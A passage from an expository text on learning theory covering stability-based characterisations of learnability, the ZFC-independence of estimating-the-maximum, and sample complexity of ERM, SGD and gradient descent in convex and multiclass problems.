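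A defender of Vapnik could reply that his theorem concerns one distribution at a time. The distribution in the calculation would then be as trivial as the cases he meant to exclude, because x is always 0 and the origin beats every other hypothesis on every example that can occur. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that they fixed x at 0 only for convenience and that readers should think of x as random.

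A small change to the distribution confirms them. Let x be ½e₁ or −½e₁ with equal probability, and keep λ = 1/2 and the coin tosses that hide coordinates. When the first coordinate is not hidden, the hypothesis with the lowest loss is x itself, so no hypothesis is best on every example. The origin still has the lowest risk, as a compromise between ½e₁ and −½e₁. For a hidden coordinate j, the risk of eⱼ exceeds its empirical risk by about 0.40 in large samples, so one-sided uniform convergence fails, and therefore strict consistency does too. The average excess risk of ERM is still at most 8/m.

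## Stability as the condition for learnability

The penalised rule learned the convex problem because replacing one training example barely changed its output. Convexity and the penalty were needed only to make the rule stable, and the rest of the argument works for any bounded loss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2010 that stability plays a similar role throughout Vapnik's general setting, where a problem is learnable exactly when some stable rule nearly minimises training error on it.

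In 1978, Rogers and Wagner used stability to analyse nearest-neighbour rules, which label a case from the most similar training cases and whose hypothesis class is too rich for uniform convergence. In 2002, Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff defined a strong form, uniform stability, and proved that it is sufficient for learning. Sayan Mukherjee and colleagues argued in 2006 that stability of ERM is also necessary. Their proof derived uniform convergence from learnability, and stability from uniform convergence, so it covered only problems such as classification and regression, where learnability implies uniform convergence.

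### Ways to measure stability

Let A(S) be the hypothesis that a rule A returns on the sample S, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the same sample with zᵢ replaced by a new example zᵢ′. The replacement form of uniform stability requires that the losses of A(S) and A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on any example differ by at most a small amount, for every sample S, position i and new example zᵢ′.

Uniform stability is too strong a requirement for most deterministic rules. Suppose each example is 0 or 1, there are two hypotheses, 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 when the hypothesis and the example differ. A rule that learns this problem must return 0 on a large sample of zeros and 1 on a large sample of ones. If we turn the zeros into ones one at a time, the answer flips at some step, and the loss changes by 1. So no deterministic rule that learns this easy problem is uniformly stable.

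Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore average over the positions. A rule has uniform replace-one stability if

(1/m) Σᵢ | f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z) − f(A(S), z) | ≤ ε_stable(m)

for every sample, all replacements and every example z, where ε_stable(m) goes to zero as m grows. A weaker property, average replace-one stability under D, requires only that

| (1/m) Σᵢ E[ f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′) − f(A(S), zᵢ′) ] | ≤ ε_stable(m)

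where E is the average over samples and replacements from D. The first loss inside the brackets is the loss on zᵢ′ when the rule trained on it, and the second is the loss on zᵢ′ when it did not.

A majority vote on zeros and ones shows how much these definitions can differ. In a sample of 1,001 examples with 501 ones, changing any of the ones to a zero flips the vote, so the first average is about one half. Such close votes are rare when the examples are fair coin tosses, so the second average is only about 0.013. A vote among just the first 31 examples keeps both averages small. Replacing any of the other 970 changes nothing, so the first average is never more than 31/1,001, or about 0.031.

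### Swapping a training example for a fresh one

Average replace-one stability is the same thing as a small expected generalisation gap. The proof for the penalised rule already relied on swapping a training example for a fresh one, and the same step works for any rule. Exchanging zᵢ and zᵢ′ changes no probability, so

E f(A(S), zᵢ) = E f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′)

Averaging the left-hand side over all positions gives the expected empirical risk of the rule. Its expected risk is E f(A(S), zᵢ′), so

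E[ F_S(A(S)) − F(A(S)) ] = (1/m) Σᵢ E[ f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′) − f(A(S), zᵢ′) ]

The right-hand side is the quantity in the definition. For the majority vote on 1,001 fair coin tosses, the risk is always one half and the training error averages 0.487, so the average gap is 0.013, as before.

For an asymptotic ERM, average stability makes the gap between training error and risk small on nearly every large sample. With other rules, an expected gap of zero could result from large gaps that cancel, with the training error far below the risk on some samples and far above it on others. This cannot happen with an asymptotic ERM because its training error is rarely much higher than its risk. Its training error is at most slightly above that of the best hypothesis h*, and on large samples the training error of h* is close to the lowest risk in H.

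Alabdulmohsin, in *Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization*, measures stability without using a loss, by how much, on average, knowing the returned hypothesis changes the probabilities for a randomly chosen training example. He proves that this change goes to zero for every distribution exactly when the expected gap goes to zero at one rate for every distribution and every bounded loss that depends on the sample only through the hypothesis. For a rule that returns the average of m coin tosses, the change is about 1/√(2πm) at worst. With 1,001 tosses that is 0.013 again, so the majority vote, which depends only on this average, has about the largest expected gap that his theorem allows.

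### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem of the 2010 paper is that a problem in the general setting is learnable if and only if some learning rule is both uniformly replace-one stable and an asymptotic ERM whose rate is the same for every distribution.

It is easy to show that such a rule learns. Its excess risk splits into three parts:

F(A(S)) − F(h*) = [F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] + [F_S(A(S)) − F_S(h*)] + [F_S(h*) − F(h*)]

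On average, the first term is at most ε_stable(m), by the swap argument. The second is at most the amount by which the rule's training error exceeds the minimum, since h* cannot have a training error below the minimum. The third averages zero because h* does not depend on the sample. Neither stability nor minimising training error is enough alone. A rule that always returns the same hypothesis is perfectly stable, and ERM on the hidden-coordinate problem minimises training error, but neither learns.

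For the other direction, suppose some rule A learns the problem, perhaps without being stable. Let A′ be the rule that runs A on the first √m examples and ignores the rest. With a million examples, A′ uses a thousand. Replacing any of the other 999,000 has no effect, so the uniform replace-one stability of A′ is at most 0.001. A′ also generalises, because the ignored examples act as a held-out set and make its training error a reliable estimate of its risk. Finally, A′ learns, although slowly, since its excess risk with a million examples is that of A with a thousand.

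It remains to show that A′ is an asymptotic ERM, even though it uses almost none of its data. Its training error is close to its risk, and its risk is close to the lowest risk in H. So we need to show that the lowest risk in H is close to the lowest training error in H. This holds for the hidden-coordinate problem with x always 0, where both are 0, although ERM may return a poor hypothesis there.

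Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that it is true of every learnable problem, by treating the sample as a distribution. Let ĥ have the lowest training error on S. Draw a much smaller sample S′ of m′ examples from S at random, with replacement, and run A on it. Then on average

F_S(ĥ) ≈ F_S(A(S′)) ≈ F(A(S′)) ≈ F(h*)

The first step holds because A learns under every distribution, including the uniform distribution on S, from which S′ is drawn. Under that distribution, the risk of a hypothesis is its training error on S. The middle step holds because nearly all of S is fresh data for A(S′). The last step also requires S′ to be distributed like a sample from D, which it is as long as no example appears in it twice. With 32 draws from a million examples, the chance of a repeat is about 1 in 2,000.

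The proof uses the uniform distribution on S, which changes with the sample, so the rule must be consistent at the same rate for all distributions. Consistency under each distribution separately would not be enough.

The theorem gives poor rates. If A learns at the rate 1/√m, the theorem guarantees only that the training error of A′ exceeds the minimum by at most 3/m^(1/8) + 8/√m. This bound is 0.54 with a million examples, and it falls below 0.1 only with more than 650 billion. The penalised rule for convex problems has far better guarantees. The theorem is useful for deciding whether a stable rule exists, but not for producing a good one.

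### Any two properties imply the third

The same result shows that, on a learnable problem, a rule that has any two of the following properties under a given distribution also has the third: it is an asymptotic ERM, it is consistent, and it generalises.

As the sample grows, an asymptotic ERM's training error approaches the lowest training error in H, a consistent rule's risk approaches the lowest risk in H, and a rule that generalises has a training error that approaches its risk. On a learnable problem, the lowest training error in H also approaches the lowest risk in H. These four differences link the four quantities in a cycle, so if any three are small, the fourth must be small too. A rule with any two of the three properties therefore has the third on a learnable problem.

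Even on a learnable problem, a rule can minimise training error, generalise or be consistent without having the other two properties. ERM on the hidden-coordinate problem only minimises training error, and a rule that always returns the same hypothesis may only generalise. The perverse rule from the first section is only consistent. It returns the sample as its finite set, where the loss is 1. It is also as unstable as a rule can be, because its loss on a new point jumps from 0 to 1 when that point enters the sample.

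So stability characterises learnable problems but not the rules that learn them. If an unstable rule learns a problem, then by the theorem some stable rule learns it too. In this example the obvious stable rule is the one that always returns the empty set, but the construction in the proof also works. Applied to only the first thousand of a million examples, the perverse rule returns a set of a thousand points, which has a training error of 0.001 on the full million instead of 1.

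The corollary can also prove that a problem is not learnable. When the loss is instead 1 outside the finite set, ERM is consistent under a continuous distribution but does not generalise, as the first section explained. It therefore has two of the three properties without the third, which is impossible on a learnable problem. In classification, if ERM does not learn, no rule does. In the general setting, ERM's failure to learn does not rule out other rules, but this argument does, using a single distribution.

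A direct argument shows why they fail. Choose a million numbers at random between 0 and 1, and let D be uniform over them. The set of all million has risk 0. A sample of a thousand gives a rule no information about where the others are, so the finite set it returns contains practically none of the others, and its risk is about 0.999. This argument relies on an unstated assumption about the rule, which matters below.

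### One rule for every learnable problem

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe a single procedure that learns any learnable problem. It allows randomised rules, which return a probability distribution over H instead of one hypothesis, and it defines a rule's loss as the average loss under that distribution.

Randomising permits a much stronger form of stability. Instead of always using the first √m examples, a rule can choose √m of them at random. Any particular example then matters only with probability 1/√m, so replacing it changes the average loss by at most 1/√m, whatever its position. By another use of the sample as a distribution, the rule's training error is also close to the minimum on every sample, not just on average. (If the loss is convex, the rule can return the average of its hypotheses and needs no randomness.)

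The procedure takes the sample size m and considers all rules that ignore the order of the examples. For each rule it adds two numbers:

- the largest amount, over all possible samples of size m, by which the rule's training error exceeds the minimum;
- the largest change in loss, over all samples and all examples, that replacing one training example can cause.

The procedure then applies the rule with the smallest sum to the actual sample. If the problem is learnable, some rule has a small sum, so the chosen rule does too. This rule learns because it is stable and has a low training error. If the best possible rate for the problem is ε(m), the procedure's excess risk is at most 4ε(√m) + 8/√m, with √m rounded down.

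Minimising only the first number would give ERM, and minimising only the second would give a rule that ignores the data. Their sum therefore resembles the penalised objective in the convex problem, except that the search is over rules instead of hypotheses.

No computer could carry out this search for a problem of any interest, because a rule must specify an output for every possible sample. If an example can take only 100 different values, there are already about 5 × 10⁵⁸ samples of size 100, even ignoring order. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the procedure "completely infeasible" and leave open whether a practical method, such as ERM with a suitable penalty, could always replace it.

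### When ERM is good on average but not with high confidence

In classification, raising the confidence of a guarantee takes few extra examples, because the number needed grows only with ln(1/δ). In the general setting, it can grow faster than this, even for a stable ERM.

In the 2010 paper's example, each data point consists of a number x between 0 and 1, drawn from a continuous distribution, and two fair coin tosses a and b, each worth +1 or −1. The two good hypotheses have losses a and −a, so both have risk 0. Every other hypothesis consists of a finite set of n numbers and a sign s. Its loss is 1 when x falls outside the set and s·b/(2n) when x falls inside. Its risk is 1, because x has probability 0 of falling inside a finite set.

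ERM usually chooses a good hypothesis. If the tosses of *a* don't sum to 0, one of the two good hypotheses has a total training loss of −1 or lower, and no bad hypothesis has a total below −1/2. If the tosses do sum to 0, both good hypotheses have a total of 0. The hypothesis for the finite set that contains all the sample points, with the right sign, then usually has a slightly negative total, so ERM returns a bad hypothesis with an excess risk of 1.

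With 1,000 examples this happens about 2.5% of the time, and with 10,000 about 0.8%. ERM is therefore consistent and stable on average, both at a rate of order 1/√m. But its probability of complete failure also falls at that rate, so getting it below one in a million would take about 640 billion examples.

Robert Schapire's 1989 method for boosting confidence fixes this with modest overhead. For a failure probability of one in a million, one splits the sample into 16 parts, runs the rule on each of the first 15, and keeps the hypothesis with the lowest loss on the last part. The rule only has to succeed on one of the 15 parts. The example therefore rules out a good high-confidence guarantee only for ERM itself on the whole sample.

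### A kind of rule instead of a number

For classification, one can often work out the VC dimension of a class by hand, as with the rectangles, but there is no comparable calculation for stability. To apply the theorem, one must find a stable asymptotic ERM or show that none exists, which is hardly easier than settling learnability directly. The proof builds the stable rule from a rule that already learns. Villa and colleagues stress that every ERM is stable on a learnable classification problem, whereas in the general setting the theorem guarantees only that some stable asymptotic ERM exists.

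The theorem narrows the search for a learning rule, since nobody needs to look beyond asymptotic ERMs. Its easy half is also a practical way to prove that a particular rule learns. *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, the conference paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues that preceded the 2010 article, gives a neater result for exact ERM. It measures stability by deleting an example instead of replacing it, and proves that for any ERM, stability in this sense, consistency and generalisation are equivalent, provided each holds at a rate that does not depend on the distribution. Unlike the 2006 proof by Mukherjee and colleagues, this proof does not use uniform convergence.

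The 2010 paper ended with the open problem of finding a more combinatorial condition for learnability, as simple as a finite VC dimension. Strong evidence that the general setting has no such condition appeared in 2019.

### A problem that the axioms of mathematics leave open

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability can be undecidable*, studied a problem they call "estimating the maximum". In their motivating example, a website owner wants to show the advertisement whose target audience visits most often, but has data on only a sample of visitors. In the abstract version, an unknown distribution covers finitely many numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner must return a finite set that has nearly the highest possible probability.

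This version keeps the finite sets and the loss of 1 outside the set, but excludes continuous distributions. The proof that the original problem is not learnable used a continuous distribution, so it does not apply directly here. Ben-David and colleagues showed that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) can neither prove nor refute that this version is learnable.

In the easy case, the whole numbers, a rule can return every number up to the largest in a sample of size m. It misses the next example only if that example is larger than all the others, which has probability at most 1/(m+1). The rule works because a single point, the maximum, is enough to reconstruct a finite set that contains the whole sample.

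Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, restate the problem as a game. Alice receives a finite set of points from X and sends some of them to Bob, who must name a finite set that contains all of Alice's points. The problem is learnable on X exactly when they can always win with a bounded number of points, which depends only on the size of X.

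The smallest infinite size is ℵ₀, the size of the set of whole numbers, and the next are ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. If X has size ℵ₁, we can order its points so that each has only countably many predecessors, and make a numbered list of each point's predecessors. Alice sends c, the last of her points in this order, and whichever of her other points has the highest number on c's list. Bob answers with c and everything on its list up to that number, a finite set containing all of Alice's points.

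Two points are therefore enough for learning. If we leave out one of m + 1 examples at random and let the rule play both parts on the rest, it gives the same answer as it would on all m + 1, unless the missing example is one of the two Alice would have sent. That answer contains the missing example. The rule therefore misses a fresh example with probability at most 2/(m+1), or about 0.002 with 1,000 examples, for every distribution on finitely many points.

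In general, Alice can succeed by sending at most k points exactly when the cardinality of X is less than ℵ_k. The proof that X must be this small turns a strategy that always saves one point on a large set into a strategy with one point fewer on a smaller infinite set. Repeating this eventually requires Bob to name, without any message, a finite set that contains every point of an infinite set, which is impossible.

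The problem is thus learnable on the interval from 0 to 1 if and only if the interval's size is ℵ_k for some finite k. If the continuum hypothesis holds, the size is ℵ₁ and the problem is learnable. But Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC neither refutes nor proves this hypothesis. It is also consistent with ZFC that the interval is larger than every ℵ_k with k finite, in which case the problem is not learnable.

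A dimension is finitary if finitely many points and hypotheses are always enough to show that it is at least d. The VC dimension is finitary, since d points and 2^d hypotheses are enough to show that it is at least d. Ben-David and colleagues showed that no finitary dimension can characterise learnability in the general setting. They did this by comparing two models of set theory in which every finitary dimension has the same value but learnability differs.

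This is consistent with the stability theorem, which applies to this problem too because its proof needs only D itself and distributions on finitely many points. The problem is learnable exactly when a stable asymptotic ERM exists, and neither statement can be proved or disproved in ZFC.

### How much the undecidable problem matters

Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, objects to calling the 2019 result "undecidable" and prefers "independent". The result is about what the axioms can prove, whereas "undecidable" usually describes questions that no computer program can answer in finite time.

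Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, makes a more serious objection. The definition of learnability allows any function from samples to hypotheses, including functions that exist only by the axiom of choice, which gives no way to construct them. The ordering in Alice's strategy also depends on this axiom. Hart shows that no learning function for this problem is Borel measurable, a mild condition that any function one could write down in the ordinary way satisfies. He thinks the paper should have been called "EMX-learning is impossible", where EMX stands for estimating the maximum.

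The argument with a million random numbers gives the same result more quickly. It assumes that a finite set chosen on the basis of a thousand random points has zero probability of containing a new random point. This is true if the rule for choosing the set is measurable, but it can fail for non-measurable rules constructed with the axiom of choice. Under the continuum hypothesis, there is such a rule whose finite set contains nearly all of the rest of the million numbers.

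Hart also points out that the interval is not essential to the advertising story. If visitors are labelled with rational numbers, one can list those numbers in a sequence and use the rule for whole numbers. Ben-David and colleagues concede that the problem may have no direct practical application. They trace the trouble to defining learnability by the existence of a function instead of an algorithm, and note that the same choice lets VC theory ignore computation.

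Hart's objection weakens the result as a fact about learning, but it does not supply the missing dimension. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) reports that other authors have since found the same obstacle elsewhere, proving independence results for estimating class proportions, for some forms of classification with many labels, and for bandit problems, in which the learner finds out only how good its own choices were. It also reports that Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2025 that no finitary dimension characterises learnability for bandit problems even when the class is finite, a failure that the size of infinite sets cannot explain.

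The 2026 paper concerns classification from positive examples only. The learner receives cases that belong to the unknown hypothesis and must return a member of H, but its error is measured on all cases. The class has VC dimension 2 and consists of all the single points and, for each marker b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, the set A together with that marker, where A is a fixed infinite set. When the sample contains several points of A and no marker, the learner has to guess which marker to include, and a wrong guess causes a large error if D often produces that marker as a negative example.

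A randomised rule can choose among the first hundred markers at random, so that it includes any particular wrong one only 1% of the time. A deterministic rule must get this variety from the sample, which it can do if A is no larger than the set of real numbers. If A is large enough, then for every deterministic rule and sample size, the rule gives the same kind of answer for every sample of distinct points from some infinite part of A. It either always returns a single point or always includes the same marker, and in both cases it fails on some distribution. For a set A of size ℵ_ω, the first size larger than every ℵ_k, Ben-David and colleagues prove that ZFC does not decide whether a deterministic rule can learn the class. For every smaller domain, including all countable ones, they prove that three combinatorial conditions, one of which is a finite VC dimension, determine whether a deterministic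 rule can learn a class.

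## How many examples different methods need in convex problems

The stability theorem characterises the problems that some rule can learn, but its proof gives poor rates. Much sharper results exist for stochastic convex optimisation, and they show how the number of examples needed differs between uniform convergence, ERM and the best rules. Let H be the unit ball in d dimensions, and let the loss be convex and 1-Lipschitz. The table gives the number of examples each guarantee needs to hold for every distribution, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

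| Guarantee | Examples needed | With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Training error is within ε of risk for every hypothesis | d/ε² | 10 billion |
| Every ERM has an excess risk of at most ε | d/ε + 1/ε² | 100 million |
| Some rule has an excess risk of at most ε | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

*Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) collects these bounds and includes the failure probability δ, which adds a term of order ln(1/δ)/ε² to every row. In classification without a perfect hypothesis, all three numbers are the same up to a constant factor. The last row comes from two rules described earlier, the penalised rule and the rule that takes one step per example.

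### Many directions in few dimensions

The hidden-coordinate problem needs about 2^m dimensions to make ERM fail with m examples, which is 2^1000 dimensions for 1,000 examples. It therefore proves only that ERM needs about log₂ d examples in d dimensions, which is 20 for a million dimensions.

Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, made the failure far more serious. The coordinate directions are at right angles to one another, and d dimensions have room for only d such directions. If directions need only be at least 60 degrees apart, there is room for 2^(d/6) of them. Let W be such a set of unit vectors. An example is a random subset V of W that contains each vector with probability 1/2, and the loss is

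f(h, V) = max( 1/2, largest ⟨w, h⟩ over w in V )

Here ⟨w, h⟩ is the inner product, which is 1 if h = w and at most 1/2 if h is any other vector in W. The loss of a vector w from W is therefore 1 when V contains w and 1/2 when it does not, so the risk of w is 3/4. The origin has the lowest possible loss, 1/2, on every example.

Any one vector is missing from all m training subsets with probability 2^−m. If m is at most d/6, at least one vector is missing from all the subsets with probability above 0.63. ERM may return that vector, because its training error is 1/2. The vector's excess risk is 1/4. So in 6,000 dimensions, 1,000 examples are too few for ERM to be reliable.

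The same set W also explains how the first two rows of the table depend on ε. The training error of w is 1/2 plus half the fraction of training subsets that contain w, and each subset contains w with probability 1/2. Across all 2^(d/6) vectors, the largest deviation of this fraction from one half is about √(d/m), and bringing it down to ε takes about d/ε² examples. For ERM to return a bad vector, however, that vector must be missing from every training subset. Feldman makes this more likely by including each vector with probability only 2ε. A missing vector then has an excess risk of only ε, but some vector is still likely to be missing with as many as d/(32ε) examples. For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 3.1 million examples, while the penalised rule's bound of √(8/m) reaches 0.01 with 80,000.

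Feldman also showed that the number of examples ERM needs can still grow linearly with the dimension d when the loss is smooth, or when a computer can evaluate it in time proportional to d. Adding a lasso-style penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, does not help either. Feldman shifts the problem to a region where all coordinates are positive, which makes the penalty linear, and then subtracts it from every loss to cancel it. The same argument fails for the squared-length penalty because that penalty is strongly convex. If convex losses are bounded but need not be Lipschitz, ERM can fail on a two-dimensional disc however many examples it has, although another rule needs only about 1/ε².

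### Why ERM needs fewer examples than uniform convergence

Feldman left open whether the worst ERM needs d/ε examples or d/ε². In *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) showed that the answer is d/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. For losses between −1 and 1, they proved that (3d/ε)·ln(40/ε) + 40/ε² examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 3/4, that every hypothesis whose training error is within ε of that of the best hypothesis h* has an excess risk of at most 40ε. The guarantee covers approximate minimisers as well as exact ones.

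Their intuition is again about coins. It takes about 1/ε² tosses to tell a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε from one with probability 1/2 − ε, but only about 1/ε to tell a probability of ε from one of 2ε. Uniform convergence involves the first kind of coin, but convexity turns ERM's task into one that involves the second.

To see where the d/ε term comes from, suppose that the loss is smooth and that h* lies inside the ball, so the slope of F at h* is zero. For each example, draw the tangent to the loss at h* and measure the height of the loss at h above this tangent. This height is never negative, because the loss is convex, and it is at most 4. Averaged over D, the tangents are flat, so the mean height is the excess risk of h. If the excess risk is at least 2ε, the chance that the average height on the sample falls below ε shrinks like e^(−cεm) for some constant c. This is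 much faster than the rate from Hoeffding's inequality, which has ε² in the exponent instead of ε. A union bound over a grid of about (1/ε)^d hypotheses then gives the d/ε term.

On the sample, the average slope of the tangents is a single nonzero vector of length about 1/√m in any number of dimensions. This accounts for the 1/ε² term.

### When every hypothesis that fits the data is bad

In Feldman's problem the origin also has the lowest training error, so an ERM that breaks ties well would succeed. Feldman asked whether ERM can fail when the minimiser is unique and the dimension is linear in the number of examples, and whether every good hypothesis can have a training error above the minimum by at least one over some power of d. Burla and Livni answered yes to both in February 2026. For every number of examples m, they construct a convex 1-Lipschitz problem in 6m dimensions where, with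 probability at least 1/2, every hypothesis whose training error is within order m^(−3/2) of the minimum has an excess risk above a fixed constant. With 10,000 examples, m^(−3/2) is one in a million, which an optimiser can reach, unlike the margin of 10⁻²¹⁵ in the 2009 example.

Each example in the construction is a whole number drawn at random from 1 to 2m, so at least half of the numbers never occur in the sample. The hypothesis has two blocks of coordinates, the code and the message. The code block contains a version of Feldman's trap, with one direction for every way of marking the 2m numbers plus or minus. On example i, the loss is high near the directions that mark i plus. The direction that marks the numbers in the sample minus and all the others plus has the lowest possible loss on every training example, but a higher loss on at least half of fresh examples.

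The empirical loss still has to be lower in this direction than at the origin. Burla and Livni explain why adding a random linear tilt to each loss does not reliably lower the average loss at the trap. Uniform convergence holds for linear losses, so the average tilt on the sample is close to its expected value at every hypothesis, and no tilt fixed in advance can lower the loss at all the possible traps at once.

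They use the message block instead. A linear term in each loss pulls this block towards a record of the example, so at the minimum the block lists which numbers occurred. Another term is the maximum of many linear functions, one for each marking, so it is convex. This term lowers the loss when the code block points in the direction that matches the recorded list, which is the trap. Small quadratic terms make the minimiser unique.

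The proof's lower bound on excess risk is small, below 0.006 even for the exact minimiser. The penalised rule's upper bound of √(8/m) falls below this only after about 220,000 examples, so the theorem concerns large samples and even larger dimensions.

This result bears on the popular idea that, in models with more parameters than examples, a typical solution that fits the data generalises, whichever algorithm found it. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed a thought experiment: pick a random solution that fits the data and see how it performs. Burla and Livni call this procedure "Guess & Check". On their problem it fails at least half the time, because in those cases no solution that fits the data generalises. They note that this is a single constructed problem and does not show that typical solutions are usually bad. But the penalised rule learns every convex Lipschitz problem, including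 this one, so its success cannot depend on a property that fitting solutions share in all convex problems.

The penalised rule always comes within order m^(−1/2) of the lowest training error, so every problem has at least one good hypothesis that close to the minimum. Burla and Livni leave open what happens at distances between m^(−3/2) and m^(−1/2) from the minimum.

The penalised rule needs an even more accurate optimiser than the problem with a fixed λ in the loss. According to Avetisyan and colleagues, a guarantee that does not depend on the dimension requires minimising a λ-strongly convex, 1-Lipschitz objective to within order λε². The penalised rule uses a λ of order ε, so the tolerance is of order ε³, or about 10⁻⁶ for ε = 0.01.

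### One pass, two passes and the full batch

In practice, people minimise training error with gradient methods. A single pass of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) over m examples, taking one step of size 1/√m per example, has excess risk of order 1/√m, which is the best possible rate.

SGD can generalise without fitting its training sample well. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) gives a problem on which the training error after one pass stays above its minimum by a constant, however large the sample, while the excess risk goes to zero at the best possible rate.

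Their examples mark each of a huge number of coordinates with 0 or, rarely, 1, and the loss includes the length of the hypothesis h over the coordinates marked 1. There are so many coordinates that at every step there is one that all the earlier examples have marked 1. A second term in the loss keeps track of such coordinates and makes SGD step along one of them. The later examples almost certainly mark it 0, so no later step undoes this one. After m steps of size 1/√m along different coordinates, h has length 1. The early training examples mark most of these coordinates 1, so the training error is high. A fresh example marks almost none of them 1, so the risk is close to zero.

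This is a natural example of a rule that is consistent but does not generalise, and so is not stable. The earlier rule was constructed for the purpose, whereas SGD is widely used.

Koren and colleagues needed a dimension exponential in m. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) reduced this to about m², and *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) reduced it to about m.

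Full-batch gradient descent uses the slope of the whole training error at every step, and its typical failure is overfitting. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, shows that with m steps of size 1/√m, its excess risk can be of order d/m + 1/√m, which is no better than that of the worst ERM. More generally, for T steps of size η in a large enough dimension, the excess risk can be at least of order

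η√T + 1/(ηT)

The first term comes from instability, and the second is there because short or few steps leave the minimisation unfinished. The best step size for a given T is T^(−3/4), which makes the sum of order T^(−1/4), so matching SGD's 1/√m takes about m² steps. Raef Bassily and colleagues had already proved in 2020 that m² steps of size m^(−3/2) are enough. With 1,000 examples, that means a million steps that each use all the examples, or a billion slope calculations, compared with a thousand for SGD.

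Even with small steps, training for too long can cause overfitting. The upper bound of Bassily and colleagues has a third term, ηT/m, which grows with the number of steps. Until recently, the known examples of overfitting from long training alone required T to be exponential in m. Burla and Livni prove that once ηT exceeds √m, the excess risk can be at least of order √(ηT/m^(3/2)). For 10,000 examples and very small steps, stopping at ηT = 100 gives the best rate, about 0.01. At ηT = 10,000 the excess risk can be about 0.1, and the upper bound no longer guarantees anything. By ηT = 1,000,000 the excess risk can be as large as a constant. It is still not known where between 10,000 and 1,000,000 the guarantee fails.

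SGD is in the same position once it reuses examples. Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove that from the end of the second pass onwards, its worst-case excess risk is of order η√T + 1/(ηT), where T now counts the steps in all passes. If the step size η stays at 1/√m, one extra pass can raise the excess risk from order 1/√m to a constant. A smaller step size helps only partly. With 10,000 examples and the best step size for each number of passes, and ignoring constants, the worst case is about 0.01 after one pass and 0.08 after two, and it returns to 0.01 only after 10,000 passes.

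This is because each example in the first pass is new to the current hypothesis. After that pass, the hypothesis can contain a record of the whole sample, and the slopes can move it towards one that does badly on new examples, as they can in full-batch descent after the first step. These proofs don't show that extra passes usually hurt. They use losses with sharp corners, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open what happens with smooth losses or on problems where uniform convergence holds.

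### Without convexity, or with whole numbers only

Cheng and colleagues show that if the loss is 1-Lipschitz on the unit ball but need not be convex, uniform convergence, ERM and the best possible rule all need about d/ε² examples. (They subtract each loss's value at the origin first, so that constant shifts do not affect uniform convergence.) No rule then has a large advantage over ERM, as some do in convex problems. In Feldman's problem, the sample does not rule out a bad hypothesis, but a rule can avoid it by staying near the origin. With a non-convex loss, the only good hypothesis can instead be in any of exponentially many places, so every rule has to find it and a penalty does not help.

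Restricting the hypotheses to points with whole-number coordinates can make learning easier. In a ball of radius R, such a point has at most R² nonzero coordinates. Cheng and colleagues find that when R² is less than d, the factor d shrinks to about R²·ln(ed/R²). For 10,000 dimensions and a radius of 3, it falls from 10,000 to about 72. ERM is again as good as any other rule, up to a constant factor.

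For smooth, strongly convex losses, the restriction instead raises the number of examples needed from order 1/ε to order 1/ε². For example, let z be the result of a coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and let the loss be (h − z)²/2. If h can be any number, the sample average has an expected excess risk of at most 1/(8m), so 13 examples bring it below 0.01. If h must be 0 or 1, the problem is to determine which side the coin favours. When the probability of a 1 is either 0.51 or 0.49, the wrong choice has an excess risk of 0.01, and telling the two cases apart takes on the order of 10,000 tosses.

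## Classification with unlimited labels

The earlier problems that are learnable without uniform convergence had unusual losses or hypotheses that do not predict labels. Learnability and uniform convergence are also not equivalent in ordinary classification with the 0–1 loss if the number of possible labels is unlimited. *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues, 2022) gives protein folding as a practical problem with no sensible upper limit on the number of labels, because each label is a three-dimensional structure.

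### A committee whose badges list its members

*Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013, the full version of a 2011 paper) gives an example that can be described with badges. Some people in a town form a committee. Each member wears a badge that lists all the members, and everyone else wears a blank badge. The learner sees the badges of a random sample of people and has to predict the badges of the others. Each hypothesis corresponds to one possible committee A. It gives the label "A" to everyone in A and "blank" to everyone else. A town of 20 people has more than a million possible labels.

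A learner who meets one committee member knows the badge of everyone in town. The problem is hard only when every badge in the sample is blank, because every committee with no members in the sample then has zero training error.

When a sample contains no members, one ERM rule answers with the empty committee, which is wrong only about members. If a random person is a member with probability at least ε, the chance that m examples include no members is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). So ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough, regardless of the town's size. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 60 examples. If no committee fits all the badges, the same kind of rule still learns, with on the order of (1/ε²)·ln(1/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples.

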